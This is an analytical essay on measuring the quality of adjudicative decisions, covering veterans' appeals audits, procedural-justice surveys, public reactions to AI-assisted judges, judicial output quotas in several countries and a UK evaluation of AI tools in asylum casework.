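The 95% figure leaves out remands, which are the court's usual remedy. The 27% figure includes remands ordered by a judge, but not the thousands that followed an agreement between the veteran's lawyer and VA's lawyer. Dividing the 411 affirmed decisions by the 7,000 to 9,000 appeals that veterans file in a year gives roughly the lowest figure.

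The dispute is mostly about those agreements. Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, said at the hearing that they work like legal settlements, usually call for more explanation and seldom lead to higher payments. The law firm replied that the Board is required by statute to explain its decisions adequately, and that a decision it doesn't adequately explain is legally defective.

A remand for poor reasoning does not show that the veteran should have won, so the 80% figure is a bad estimate of how often the Board reaches the wrong result. But a veteran who can't tell why a claim failed has received a faulty decision, and the Board's preferred statistic leaves such cases out.

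### What the government's auditors found in 2023

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined the Board's revised review process. Curda (2023), in *VA Disability Benefits*, presented the findings at the same hearing.

By then reviewers were reading about 300 randomly chosen drafts a month and working through checklists. They looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable". These included mistakes that damaged a veteran's experience of the process, failures to follow the correct procedure, and mistakes of fact or law that clearly changed the outcome. When a reviewer suspected an error, most of the team and its chief had to agree before the team could send the judge a memo, which the judge could ignore.

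In fiscal year 2022 the reviewers read 1,779 drafts under the newer of the Board's two appeal procedures and found at least one error in 144 of them, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, just below the 92% target. Curda estimated that up to 2,220 of the year's 23,529 decisions under that procedure might have reached veterans with errors. The true number could have been lower because judges may have corrected some of the drafts, but the Board did not check.

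The record-keeping was also poor. One official calculated the accuracy rate, and nobody checked the work. The Board had lost the original data for two of the four years GAO examined, and when it tried to reconstruct them, the results did not match the rates it had reported. It also supplied two versions of its error data, and officials could not explain why they differed.

The Board had also not studied why errors happened. The most common error, 31% of the total in 2020 to 2022, was sending a claim back to VA's benefits staff unnecessarily. Errors in judging which issues the Board had the power to decide fell from about 20% of the total to 4% in 2022, and officials did not know why. About three-quarters of the reasons recorded for the court's remands concerned inadequate explanations, but the Board had not analysed what caused those either.

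GAO recommended that the Board write down its procedures for calculating accuracy, track what judges do with the memos, investigate the causes of common errors and remands, and study how to evaluate consistency among judges.

The Board rejected only the recommendation on consistency. It argued that judges should be free to apply the law differently to different facts, and that nobody should force them to decide alike. GAO replied that measuring differences does not force anyone to change a decision, and that large differences may reveal a shared misunderstanding of the law. The Social Security Administration, which decides claims for federal disability benefits, has used "heat maps" for this purpose, to show whether many judges make a particular error or one judge keeps making it.

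GAO's argument is better because an institution that refuses to look for inconsistency cannot tell legitimate differences of judgment from mistakes that training would fix. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) had already reported that VA did not assess consistency, even though VA acknowledged that equally competent adjudicators could reach different decisions on the same evidence.

### What the Board has changed

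According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), the Board adopted written procedures in December 2024 and began to call its measure the "quality assurance rate" instead of the "accuracy rate". An official from the Budget Office now certifies the data and the calculation. Judges have ten days to respond to an error memo, and the Board bases its compliance rate on the share who say they have corrected the error or will do so. Officials report high compliance.

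GAO closed the recommendations on written procedures and on tracking memos. The other two were still open as of its latest notes, from 2025. The Board had hired a consultant to help it study the causes of errors and remands, but it still disagreed with GAO about consistency.

The new name is more modest, and the new procedures make the figure easier to verify, but GAO's notes don't describe any change in what counts as an error. If reviewers still look only for undebatable mistakes, the measure is as lenient as before, although the Board can now calculate it more reliably.

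A bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in June 2025, the *Veterans Claims Quality Improvement Act of 2025*, would go further and require the Board to correct the errors it finds before it issues a decision, as far as practicable. The Board would also have to consider the court's remands when deciding how to measure quality, which would address the gap between the two standards more directly. Open States (2025), a site that tracks legislation, lists a subcommittee hearing later that month as the bill's last action.

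### Separating review from appraisal

ACUS advises agencies not to use quality review data in ways that could improperly influence decisions or personnel matters. It also says reviewers should not have to fear consequences for their own jobs from the people whose work they check. Federal law forbids agencies from rating the job performance of administrative law judges, who hear cases at many agencies. The Board's judges are not administrative law judges, and their performance reviews cover the quality of their work.

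Small samples are a practical reason for caution when comparing individual judges. The Board's reviewers read about 3,600 drafts a year, which would be 36 per judge if divided among 100 judges. If every judge made errors in exactly 8% of drafts, the average judge would have about three errors in the sample, but about six of the 100 would have six or more by chance. A manager who disciplined those six would be punishing judges who were no more error-prone than the rest.

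Using audit data to appraise judges could also make the data worse. If a memo may harm a colleague's career, the reviewer has a reason to let a doubtful case pass, and the judge has a reason to contest every memo. Both have more reason to be candid if managers use the data only for feedback and training.

### AI that checks drafts

Most agencies have the resources to review only a small sample of decisions, but AI could let them check every draft. The Regulatory Review describes a Social Security tool that checks draft decisions for more than 30 types of possible error and flags any it finds for the adjudicator before the decision goes out. ACUS recommends that agencies with large caseloads consider using AI to find likely errors, provided that it supports the reviewers' judgment and does not replace it.

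No agency appears to have published an evaluation in 2025 or 2026 showing how often such a tool's flags are correct or whether the decisions it checks fare better on appeal. The closest recent figures concern VA's first decisions on disability claims, before any appeal to the Board. The government technology publication MeriTalk reports that average processing time fell from 141.5 days to 80.7 under the second Trump administration, while accuracy rose to 94.02%. Officials credit automation, but the accuracy figure is the department's own, and nobody compared similar claims processed with and without the new tools. The automation also helps staff process claims rather than audit decisions.

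Checking every draft would create a lot of work. Suppose an agency produces 100,000 drafts a year and 8% contain an error. A tool that catches three-quarters of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones will flag 6,000 drafts correctly and 9,200 incorrectly. Somebody must then look at 15,200 drafts, more than four times as many as the Board's reviewers read in a year. Because most of the flags will be false alarms, busy adjudicators may soon start to dismiss them without reading the file.

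An AI checker could also make the audit a less reliable measure of decision quality. Suppose reviewers normally find a listed error in 8 of every 100 drafts, and a tool that checks for the same errors prompts judges to correct 6 of those drafts before review. The reported accuracy rate will rise from 92% to 98%. The drafts will have fewer listed errors, but if the tool cannot detect a weak explanation or a neglected medical report, the court may send back as many cases as before. To find out whether the decisions better meet the court's standard, the agency would need reviewers to apply that standard to a random sample of drafts without knowing which ones the tool had checked.

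## Surveys: whether the parties felt fairly treated

Appeal judges, fellow adjudicators and auditors can read a decision, but they rarely see how the institution treated the parties, who know this at first hand. When a court surveys the parties, it mostly measures procedural justice, or how fair they found the process. Their answers may reveal problems that may not appear in any file, such as a judge who interrupts everyone or a hearing that nobody understood. The answers are much weaker evidence about whether the decision was correct.

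### From mock trials to traffic court

In the 1970s, the social psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran laboratory experiments on which kinds of trial people consider fair. They compared adversary trials, in which each side's lawyer presents evidence, with inquisitorial trials, in which the court does more of the investigating. In one experiment, participants accused of business espionage in a simulated case favoured the adversary trial, as did observers. Students in the United States, England, France and Germany also preferred it when they could choose a procedure.

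A later experiment, *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution of Conflicts*, separated the effects of the procedure and the verdict. The researchers led 111 male undergraduates to believe that they were charged with wrongdoing, though each knew he was innocent. Each student went through an adversary or a non-adversary trial and then heard a verdict of innocent or guilty. Some rated the trial before the verdict and others after.

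The students considered the adversary trial fairer. They also considered its verdict fairer, more accurate and less biased, although the researchers controlled the verdicts. Every student was innocent, so the researchers knew the correct verdict, which real courts do not. A procedure can evidently raise people's confidence in a verdict without making it more accurate.

Diamond and Zeisel's *Book Review* of Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book questioned how far such results apply outside the laboratory. College students may differ from other adults, and the experiments' inquisitorial trials were sometimes parodies of real ones. In European courts, lawyers on both sides suggest evidence and may ask questions after the judge has finished.

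Thibaut and Walker thought people mainly want some control over the process. Later researchers found that people value a chance to speak even when it is unlikely to change the result, because it shows they are recognized as members of the community. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) trace this shift in explanation, from control to relationships, in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*.

For *The Role of Perceived Injustice in Defendants' Evaluations of Their Courtroom Experience*, the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed defendants in traffic and misdemeanor cases. Once he accounted for perceived fairness, the outcome of the case explained nothing more about their attitudes to judges and courts. *Procedural Justice in Felony Cases* found that perceived fairness also mattered to defendants facing serious charges in three cities.

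Winners can still rate a court higher than losers do. If a defendant decides that the judge was fair because the judge let him off, the effect on his rating appears in Tyler's analysis as an effect of fairness, not of the outcome.

### What courts ask

Tyler and later researchers usually divide procedural justice into four components: voice, neutrality, respect and trustworthy motives. American courts often measure it with a questionnaire from CourTools, a set of performance measures explained in the National Center for State Courts' *Access and Fairness* (2022). The table matches each component with the closest statement in the questionnaire.

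| Component | What the parties judge | Closest statement |
|---|---|---|
| Voice | Whether they could tell their side before the decision | "I had a chance to tell my side of the story" |
| Neutrality | Whether the adjudicator relied on facts and applied the same rules to everyone | "I was treated the same as everyone else" |
| Respect | Whether the adjudicator and staff were polite and took their rights seriously | "I was treated with respect" |
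| Trustworthy motives | Whether the adjudicator sincerely tried to reach a fair result | None |

People rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Ten statements concern access, such as whether the forms were clear. Another six concern fairness, and only people who took part in a hearing or trial see them. Besides voice and equal treatment, they cover whether the court handled the case fairly overall, and whether the person could follow the proceeding, felt comfortable speaking and knew what to do next.

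None of the six survey items covers the reasons for the decision. A court that used AI to draft clearer explanations would have to add a question to find out whether the parties understood why they had won or lost.

The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), a body of the Council of Europe, offers courts model questionnaires, with separate versions for court users and for lawyers. Separating the groups makes sense because they see courts differently. When the Massachusetts Trial Court ran the American survey in June 2023, respondents who were neither lawyers nor jurors, most of them parties, gave lower ratings than lawyers and jurors did on every measure of fairness. If a court combined all the answers, its score could rise just because more jurors replied.

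Many American states also run judicial performance evaluations, in which lawyers rate the judges they have appeared before on qualities such as legal knowledge, impartiality and temperament. Lawyers can compare judges and recognise legal mistakes that a party would miss. The Canadian refugee lawyers whom Norris surveyed tended to rate more consistent judges higher, so these ratings carry some information about decision quality.

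But lawyers have also won or lost cases before the judges they rate, and some may hold prejudices about a judge's sex or race. An evaluator can look for prejudice by comparing the ratings of judges with similar caseloads and reversal rates. A gap in ratings between men and women with similar records would suggest prejudice but not prove it, because the judges might behave differently in the courtroom.

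### Who answers and who is missing

The CourTools guide suggests recruiting respondents with posters, cards, tables at the courthouse exits and links at the end of remote hearings. A court that relies on posters can't calculate a response rate, because it doesn't know how many people saw them. The guide also advises judges and bailiffs to encourage people to take part. This probably brings in more replies, but a nervous litigant may hesitate to criticise a court whose bailiff has just handed over the survey.

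Survey results can be far off when few parties respond. Suppose a court surveys 1,000 parties, 200 reply, and 160 of those agree that the court handled their case fairly. The court can report 80% agreement, but the true figure for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 16%, if none of the other 800 would have agreed, to 96%, if all of them would have.

Some courts acknowledge that their samples are weak. The Oregon Judicial Department's *Access and Fairness Survey Pilot Courts Report* (2018) cautions that its four courts served 15% of the state's population and collected answers on one or two days each. The Nebraska Supreme Court Access to Justice Commission's *Court User Survey Report* (2022) calls for more replies from people who are not White. Black and Hispanic users gave the Massachusetts courts lower ratings, so a survey that misses such users is likely to make a court look better than it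 is.

People who give up before a hearing are harder to reach. An exit survey would miss most British immigration appellants who withdraw, for example. Many benefits claimants never have a hearing because an examiner decides their claims from documents alone, so the six fairness statements would not apply to them.

An institution can contact these people directly, since it has their addresses. Another option is to survey the general population. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *Courts and Communities Survey Methodology Report* (2025) describes a national survey of this kind, on opinions and experiences of American courts. A population survey can include people who abandoned a case, but few respondents will have had a recent case in any one court, so it is of little use for evaluating a tool that one court has just adopted.

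### Adjusting for the result

The CourTools guide shows courts how to compare ratings by venue, legal representation and race, but its questionnaire has no question about who won. The guide focuses on treatment because, it says, treatment shapes people's experience of court more than winning or losing does. Even if that is right, a change in the share of winners can distort a comparison of ratings between two years.

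Brockner and Wiesenfeld (1996), in *An integrative framework*, argue that researchers should study the effects of outcome and procedure together. A fair procedure generally improves people's reactions more when they received a bad result, so an analyst needs to know how winners and losers each responded.

Suppose a benefits tribunal adopts an AI tool, and its survey gives these average ratings out of 5:

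| | Before the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claimants who won | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Claimants who lost | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Share who won | 60% | 40% |
| Overall average | 3.92 | 3.78 |

The overall average fell although winners and losers both gave higher ratings than before. To remove the effect of the changing mix, an analyst can recalculate both averages as if half of the claimants had won each time. The average then rises from 3.8 to 3.9. With data on individual claimants, a regression does the same job:

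rating = b₀ + b₁(won) + b₂(AI) + b₃(won × AI)

Here b₀ is the average rating from losers before the tool (3.2), b₁ is how much higher the winners' average was (1.2), b₂ is the change in the losers' average when the tribunal uses AI (0.1), and b₃ is the change in the winners' average minus the change in the losers' (0). The analyst can add other variables, such as the type of case and whether the claimant had a lawyer.

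Courts also know who won and who lost among the people who did not reply. If winners reply more often than losers, the analyst can give losers' answers more weight so that each group counts in proportion to its real share. This does not correct the bias among losers if the angriest are the least likely to reply.

Adjustment can also hide the harm that an evaluation should detect. If the tool caused the drop in successful claims, a fifth of claimants lost cases they would otherwise have won, yet the adjusted survey would show an improvement of 0.1 points. An institution should therefore also report the win rate and the unadjusted ratings, and investigate any change in who wins.

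### Satisfied with a wrong decision

A tribunal can listen politely, explain its decision clearly and still refuse a claim that the law required it to grant. If the claimant leaves satisfied, the survey will record a success. The claimant may not know enough law to notice the mistake, and the experiment with the innocent students suggests that being treated well would make the decision seem more accurate.

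Defenders of the surveys reply that fair treatment is valuable for its own sake. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron, whom Chen and colleagues cite, argues that legal procedures show respect by treating people as having their own view of how the law applies to them. This is a good reason to measure treatment separately, since a court that humiliates people has failed them even if every ruling is right. But it is not a reason to let good treatment offset wrong refusals.

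They also reply that people who feel fairly treated are more likely to accept decisions and obey the law. The evidence is strong for effects on attitudes but weaker for effects on behaviour. Tyler's traffic study measured what defendants thought of judges and courts, not whether they later paid their fines. Some surveys also ask people whether they obey the law, but any link they find may arise because law-abiding people think better of the authorities.

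Supporters of drug treatment courts, where a judge speaks regularly with each offender, attribute lower reoffending partly to how fairly participants feel treated in those conversations. But participants also receive treatment and supervision, so a lower reoffending rate does not show how much the conversations contributed. A better test would randomly assign some defendants to hear a fuller explanation from the judge and then check court records for unpaid fines and missed appointments.

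Even if the effect on compliance is real, it is not always good. A claimant who accepts a wrong refusal does not appeal, so no higher body corrects the error. An institution that treated people better without making better decisions could see its survey scores rise and its reversals per decision fall. Better treatment would have caused both changes, so an evaluator would be wrong to count them as independent signs of quality.

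*How Do the Courts Create Popular Legitimacy* contrasts the view that people value procedure in itself with the view that they use it as a clue to whether the court found the truth. If the second view is right, a tool that makes a process look more careful without making it so will mislead them.

### When AI makes the decision

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* tested whether Americans think an AI judge is less fair than a human one. Participants read about a man named John Smith, who lost his case in every version. In the first experiment, with 1,710 people in September 2020, he failed to get a refund for a camera, was refused bail on a drug charge, or received the maximum sentence for manslaughter. A human or an algorithm decided the case, and the text described both as highly competent.

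Chen and colleagues also varied whether John had a hearing and whether anyone could work out how the decision-maker had reached the result. When the algorithm held the hearing, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words. A second experiment, run in March 2021 with 5,086 people, used only the bail case. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

| Change in the story | Effect in first experiment | Effect in second experiment |
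|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.47 | −0.58 |
| John has a hearing | +0.30 | +0.29 |
| The decision is interpretable | +0.31 | +0.30 |

In the second experiment, a hearing and an interpretable decision together raised fairness ratings by about 0.58 points, as much as using an algorithm instead of a human judge lowered them. These figures suggest that people would consider an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither. A hearing raised the algorithm's ratings too, and there was no clear evidence that it helped a human judge more, although an essay in The Nation (2026) argues that machines cannot reproduce the feeling of having somebody listen to your argument.

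Chen and colleagues then estimated how much different factors contributed to the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it, beliefs about thoroughness for 27%, doubts about whether the decision-maker understood John for 12%, and doubts about voice for 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that nobody can verify, but they suggest that people's fairness ratings rest partly on guesses about accuracy, which parties are poorly placed to assess.

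The type of case affected fairness ratings more than the type of judge did. When a human decided, participants rated the manslaughter sentence about 1.4 points fairer than the camera refund. An institution that compares ratings before and after it adopts AI should check that it is still deciding the same kinds of cases.

### When AI assists a human judge

Courts in 2026 mostly use AI to help adjudicators, so comparing humans with robots is less relevant than comparing judges who use AI with judges who don't. Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) made the latter comparison in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*. They recruited 1,800 Americans, with equal numbers of Black, Hispanic and White people, and asked them to read about a bail or sentencing decision and rate it on five-point scales.

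| How the judge decided | Procedural justice | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| By expertise alone | 3.44 | 3.32 |
| By expertise and an AI tool | 3.35 | 3.24 |
| By relying fully on the tool | 3.21 | 3.14 |

Consulting AI lowered the judge's procedural justice ratings slightly, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The scale may understate the effect, because three of its four items were about judges in general, and one short story would hardly change participants' views of them. When participants instead chose words to describe the judge, the scores were 7.2 for a judge who relied on expertise alone, 5.6 for expertise with AI and 1.4 for AI alone.

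Two studies from 2026 found no overall drop in ratings when a judge consults AI. In an online experiment with 264 people, *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) found that participants considered AI decisions less fair than human ones, and joint human–AI decisions about as fair as human ones. But each of the three groups had only about 88 people, so the experiment would probably have missed a difference as small as the one Fine and colleagues found.

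*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. Some participants read about a judge who received an algorithm's recommendation but kept the final say. Overall, this arrangement removed the fairness gap, even when the judge reviewed the case only briefly.

That is worrying for anyone who uses surveys to check human oversight. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which token review by a person makes a faulty automated process look legitimate. A judge who signs AI drafts after a glance may get the same ratings from the parties as one who reads every file.

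The studies' findings on race differ. In the experiment by Fine and colleagues, Black participants gave higher procedural justice ratings (3.39) than White (3.32) or Hispanic participants (3.30). The researchers interpret this as greater openness to AI, but the averages include ratings of the judge who used no AI. The overall test of whether race changed the effect of AI was not statistically significant, although the pattern differed between bail and sentencing.

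The seminar abstract for *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (Hermstrüwer, 2026) reports that Black participants in the experiments rated AI-assisted courts less fair than White participants did. The published article adds that human review only partly closed the gap among Black liberals. A court that adopts AI should collect enough survey responses from each group to detect such differences among its own users.

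### Disclosure

Participants in all of these experiments read a description of a decision-maker, and no AI decided anything about them, so the results measure reactions to the description. A court can survey real parties, but those who don't know that AI played a part in their case cannot rate its use.

Most parties probably don't know when AI has assisted in their case. Courts already use AI in ways that mostly go unnoticed, according to The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026). A syndicated article, KOTA Radio's *Survey finds 73 percent of Californians unaware courts use AI*, reports that no California or federal rule requires a court to tell litigants that AI helped prepare a ruling, though a pilot such as the one in Los Angeles can have its own rules.

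AI use can affect the parties' ratings even when they don't know about it. If a judge relies on an AI summary and asks fewer questions, the parties may feel that nobody listened, without knowing why. They may rate the hearing higher if the summary leaves the judge better prepared. Ratings from parties who don't know about the tool therefore reflect how it affected their experience, but not what they would think of its use.

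*The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, trust fell even when the notice explained that AI had only proofread the work or that a human had reviewed it. It fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use. This research concerned AI at work in general, and the 2026 court experiments found little or no penalty for AI-assisted judges, so the effect on parties could be smaller.

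Suppose the parties' average rating is 4.0 in cases without AI, 4.1 where the judge used it without their knowledge, and 3.8 where the judge used it and told them. Using the tool raised ratings by 0.1 points, and disclosing it lowered them by 0.3. A court that compared only the 4.0 and the 3.8 would wrongly conclude that the tool had made hearings worse.

A court may be unwilling to hide AI use from some parties for a study, especially if their finding out later would damage trust more than telling them at the start. It could instead notify all parties that the judge may use AI, then randomly choose the cases in which the judge does. Because both groups would receive the same notice, any difference in their ratings beyond chance would come from the tool's effect on how the judge handled the case. The comparison would not show how much the notice itself lowered both groups' ratings.

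## Observation: output targets and AI tools already in use

Reversal rates, audits and surveys all become less reliable when an adjudicator's pay or job depends on them. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers use it for control. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The Board of Veterans' Appeals used its accuracy rate as a target, and reviewers could keep the rate high by overlooking errors.

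### Why rewarding one task can harm another

Two other economists, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explained the mechanism in 1991 with a model of a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. A court, for example, might measure how many cases a judge closes but not how carefully the judge reads the files.

The judge has to divide her time and energy between the two tasks. On a fixed salary she will do some of each, because most people would rather do their job than sit idle, and she has no financial reason to favour either. If the court pays a bonus for each closed case, she earns extra for time spent closing cases but not for careful reading, so she shifts effort from reading to closing cases until one more hour of either is worth the same to her.

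Suppose an hour spent closing cases is worth 10 points of satisfaction to her, and her xth hour of careful reading each week is worth 30 − x points, because the first hours reveal the most. Without a bonus, she reads for 20 hours a week. A bonus worth 5 points per hour of closing cases cuts her reading to 15 hours, and a bonus worth 20 points cuts it to zero.

If careless decisions do enough harm, it is best to pay no bonus for output. Holmström and Milgrom used this result to explain why many employers pay fixed salaries even when they could measure part of the work. The result assumes that workers will make an effort without a bonus, and there is some evidence that judges do. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, Ash and MacLeod (2014) studied the 1,700 judges who sat on American state supreme courts from 1947 to 1994. Their results are consistent with judges wanting to make good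 decisions and, at the margin, preferring quality to quantity.

An AI tool that helps a judge close cases faster could leave her more time to read. But if her managers raise her output target to match the time saved, she has no more time than before.

### Case quotas for American immigration judges

In October 2018, the US Justice Department began to rate immigration judges on their output. The performance plan posted by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA, 2018) required judges to complete 700 cases a year and keep their remand rate below 15% to be rated satisfactory.

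The ceiling on remands was a weak safeguard. Blasingame, Boyd and colleagues, who studied the quotas, describe it as a share of the judge's cases, not of appeals. On that reading, a judge could have 104 of her 700 cases sent back by higher bodies and still pass. Judges could also meet both goals by ordering people deported when they missed a hearing. Such an "in absentia" order closes a case quickly and is unlikely to produce a remand, because the person cannot appeal it directly.

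Blasingame and colleagues followed 335 judges who heard cases both in the year before the quotas and in the year after. They matched each later decision with earlier ones by the same judge, in the same place, in cases with the same recorded features, such as nationality and whether the person had a lawyer.

| | Year before | Year after | Unadjusted change | Estimated effect after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
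| In absentia removal orders, share of hearings | 13.4% | 18.3% | +4.9 points | about +1 point |
| Removal orders on the merits, share of cases | 30.7% | 38.8% | +8.1 points | +2.2 points |

The matched estimates imply roughly 5,000 extra in absentia orders and almost 7,000 extra removal orders on the merits in the first year. Judges registered as Democrats became 1.6 points more likely to issue in absentia orders and 3.6 points more likely to order removal on the merits, while the change among Republicans was too small to distinguish from chance. A quota for completed cases does not by itself favour removal, so this pattern suggests some judges were also responding to what they thought the administration wanted.

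Other policies changed around the same time, however. In June 2018, the attorney general restricted asylum for victims of domestic and gang violence, which could have raised removals without any quota. Blasingame and colleagues still found an increase when they compared only the two months on either side of October, which makes the June ruling a less likely explanation. But *Executive Control of Agency Adjudication*, a study of how presidents influence these courts, leaves the quotas out for "lack of a credible research design". Even if the quotas caused the extra removal orders, the data do not show how many of those orders were wrong.

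The chief immigration judge suspended judges' individual targets on October 19, 2021, in a message reproduced in AILA's *Imposing Numeric Quotas on Judges Threatens the Independence and Integrity of Courts*. The second Trump administration has not restored them. *Case Priorities and Immigration Court Performance Measures* (2025), a memo from EOIR, which runs the immigration courts, instead sets nine targets for each court as a whole. One target, which covers most removal cases of people not in detention, is to finish 95% of them within a year. None of the nine concerns remands or reversals.

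The memo also defends the old quota of 700 cases a year on the grounds that 735 judges completed an average of about 958 cases each in fiscal year 2024 without a quota. That average shows that 700 was attainable, but not that judges can decide that many cases well, because it doesn't measure how closely they examined each file.

EOIR (2026) has since announced a record of nearly 974,000 completed cases in fiscal year 2026. *Breakneck pace in immigration courts is driving up deportation orders* (Gonzalez and Mayes-Osterman, 2026) describes how some of these cases ended. Courts held more than 1,300 "mega" hearings in June 2026, nearly three times as many as a year earlier, and often assigned one judge dozens or hundreds of cases in a day. Many people had little more than a month to prepare, down from about six months, and record numbers missed their hearings and received deportation orders.

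EOIR responded that judges were still handling cases fairly and that delay harms people with valid claims. Both may be true in many cases, but a deportation order for a missed hearing counts as much in the record as a decision after a full hearing.

### Bonuses for Spanish judges

Spain tied judges' pay to their output in 2004. The country's judicial council had assigned a standard number of hours to each type of case (Contini, Mohr and Velicogna, 2014, *Formula over Function?*). A judge's productivity was the total standard hours for the cases she decided, divided by the hours she was expected to spend on cases.

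In a civil court of first instance, a large claim counted for 12 standard hours and a mortgage proceeding for one, and the annual benchmark was 1,320 hours. A judge who decided 60 large claims and 600 mortgage proceedings would score (60 × 12 + 600 × 1) / 1,320 = 100%. Judges who exceeded 120% received a bonus of 5% of their salary. To reach 120%, this judge would need another 264 standard hours, from either 22 more large claims or 264 more mortgage proceedings. She would have a reason to choose whichever took less real time.

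In *Performance Pay and Judicial Production*, Bagues and Esteve-Volart compared judges' output in early 2003 and late 2005. Average output rose by 7%, and more judges finished just above the 120% threshold. But the number who produced more than 160% of the benchmark fell by about a quarter. These judges lost no money by working hard, so the model of competing tasks does not explain why they cut back. Bagues and Esteve-Volart suggest that the bonus weakened their intrinsic motivation.

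Judges also adjusted when the thresholds changed. The Spanish Supreme Court struck down the first scheme in 2006, partly because its criteria were not objective enough. A revised version in 2008 added a 3% bonus for judges between 100% and 120% of the benchmark and removed the threat of a pay cut for those below 80%, which the council had never carried out. Fewer judges then finished just above 120%, and more finished just above 100% or below 80%.

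These figures measure output in standard hours and do not show whether judges made worse decisions to reach the thresholds. In *La perniciosa influencia de las retribuciones*, Doménech Pascual uses a theoretical model and some empirical evidence to argue that some judges gamed the scheme in ways that harmed due process. He concludes that Spain should not pay judges this way.

### Lighter caseloads in Israel

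If pressure to produce leads judges to take less care, relieving it should lead them to take more. Engel and Weinshall (2020), in *Manna from Heaven for Judges*, tested this in Israel, where six senior registrars began hearing cases in two of the country's six magistrates' court districts in 2012, reducing each civil judge's caseload there by an estimated 14%. The authorities had chosen the two districts for the location of their court buildings, not for their judges' performance.

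Engel and Weinshall drew a random sample of 2,085 small claims from before and after the change in all six districts. Small claims suited the study because courts assigned them to judges at random and most of the parties were private individuals without lawyers. In the four districts without new registrars, the measures of judges' work and the results of cases stayed about the same. In the two districts with new registrars, judges became more likely to hear witnesses and to decide cases on the merits, and they wrote fuller opinions. Plaintiffs there became at least 18% more likely to win everything they asked for.

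An institution that only counted cases could easily have missed this. An earlier study, *The productivity of judges in the courts of Israel*, found that when courts appointed more judges, each judge completed fewer cases and total output stayed the same. The judges may have been spending the extra time on better decisions, but a court manager might conclude that the new judges were a waste of money.

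The results are still not direct evidence of accuracy. Hearing more witnesses should help a judge find the facts, but the researchers had no independent way to check whether the additional winning plaintiffs deserved to win. *Judging fast or slow*, a follow-up, found that lighter caseloads particularly helped female and Arab plaintiffs. That would fit with busy judges relying more on stereotypes, though the paper also considers other explanations, such as differences in how readily people settle or withdraw their claims.

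The Israeli judges also had fewer cases to decide, while a judge with an AI tool may have the same number and spend less time on each. The study suggests that judges will use spare time to do better work, but only if the institution lets them keep that time.

### Chinese judges and the fear of reversal

Adding a quality measure to an output target may not solve the problem, because people can game quality measures too. In many Chinese courts, judges' bonuses and promotions depended partly on the share of their decisions that a higher court reversed or remanded. Judges could protect their records by asking the higher court how to decide a difficult case before they ruled, a practice known as *qingshi*, or requesting instructions.

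Consultation can greatly lower the reversal rate. For example, a court's judges might decide 1,000 cases, of which the higher court would reverse 30 without consultation. If the judges identify the 50 riskiest cases, which include 24 of those 30, and follow the higher court's advice in each, reversals may fall from 3% of all decisions to 0.6%.

The advice may have improved some of the 50 decisions, since more senior judges have considered them. But any appeal then goes to a court that has already given its opinion, often without hearing from the parties. So the appeal is no longer an independent check, and the lower reversal rate does not show that the judges have become better at deciding cases themselves.

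China's Supreme People's Court has tried to weaken these incentives. In late 2014 it stopped ranking the provincial high courts on their performance figures and told them to drop unreasonable targets. Rules issued in 2015 also protect judges from liability when a court later changes their decision because of new evidence or a reasonable difference in legal interpretation. But Chinese courts have continued to evaluate judges with numerical indicators, so some of the pressure remains.

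AI could allow similar consultation without any contact between judges. A judge could use a tool trained on a higher court's past rulings to predict which result that court would uphold. If she followed its predictions even where she thought the higher court was wrong, fewer of her decisions would be reversed.

### AI summaries and searches in British asylum cases

The UK Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) is one of the few evaluations of AI assistance for working adjudicators. It covers two tools that caseworkers tried between May and December 2024. One summarises asylum interview transcripts, which can exceed 50 pages. The other finds and summarises the department's information about conditions in an applicant's country.

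| | Interview summaries | Country information search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 in a second phase | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with and without the tool | 334 and 95 | 270 and 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes (32% of transcript review) | 37 minutes |

The time savings came from caseworkers' own logs, and the 23 minutes cover only the time caseworkers spent on transcripts. Technical specialists checked every summary before a caseworker saw it, and continuing those checks would reduce the net saving.

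The specialists removed 9% of the summaries because they were inaccurate or incomplete, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way. The pilot therefore tested only screened summaries. If complicated interviews were more likely to produce faulty summaries, the remaining cases would also have been easier on average.

Reviewers checked the quality of a sample of decisions from each group and upheld a similar proportion in both, so the Home Office concluded that neither tool had affected quality. The evidence for that conclusion is weak because the Home Office did not report how many decisions the reviewers checked or what proportion they upheld. Even if they had checked all 429 cases in the summary pilot and upheld 90% of each group, the margin of error on the difference would have been about seven percentage points, so an increase of several defective decisions per hundred could easily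 have gone undetected.

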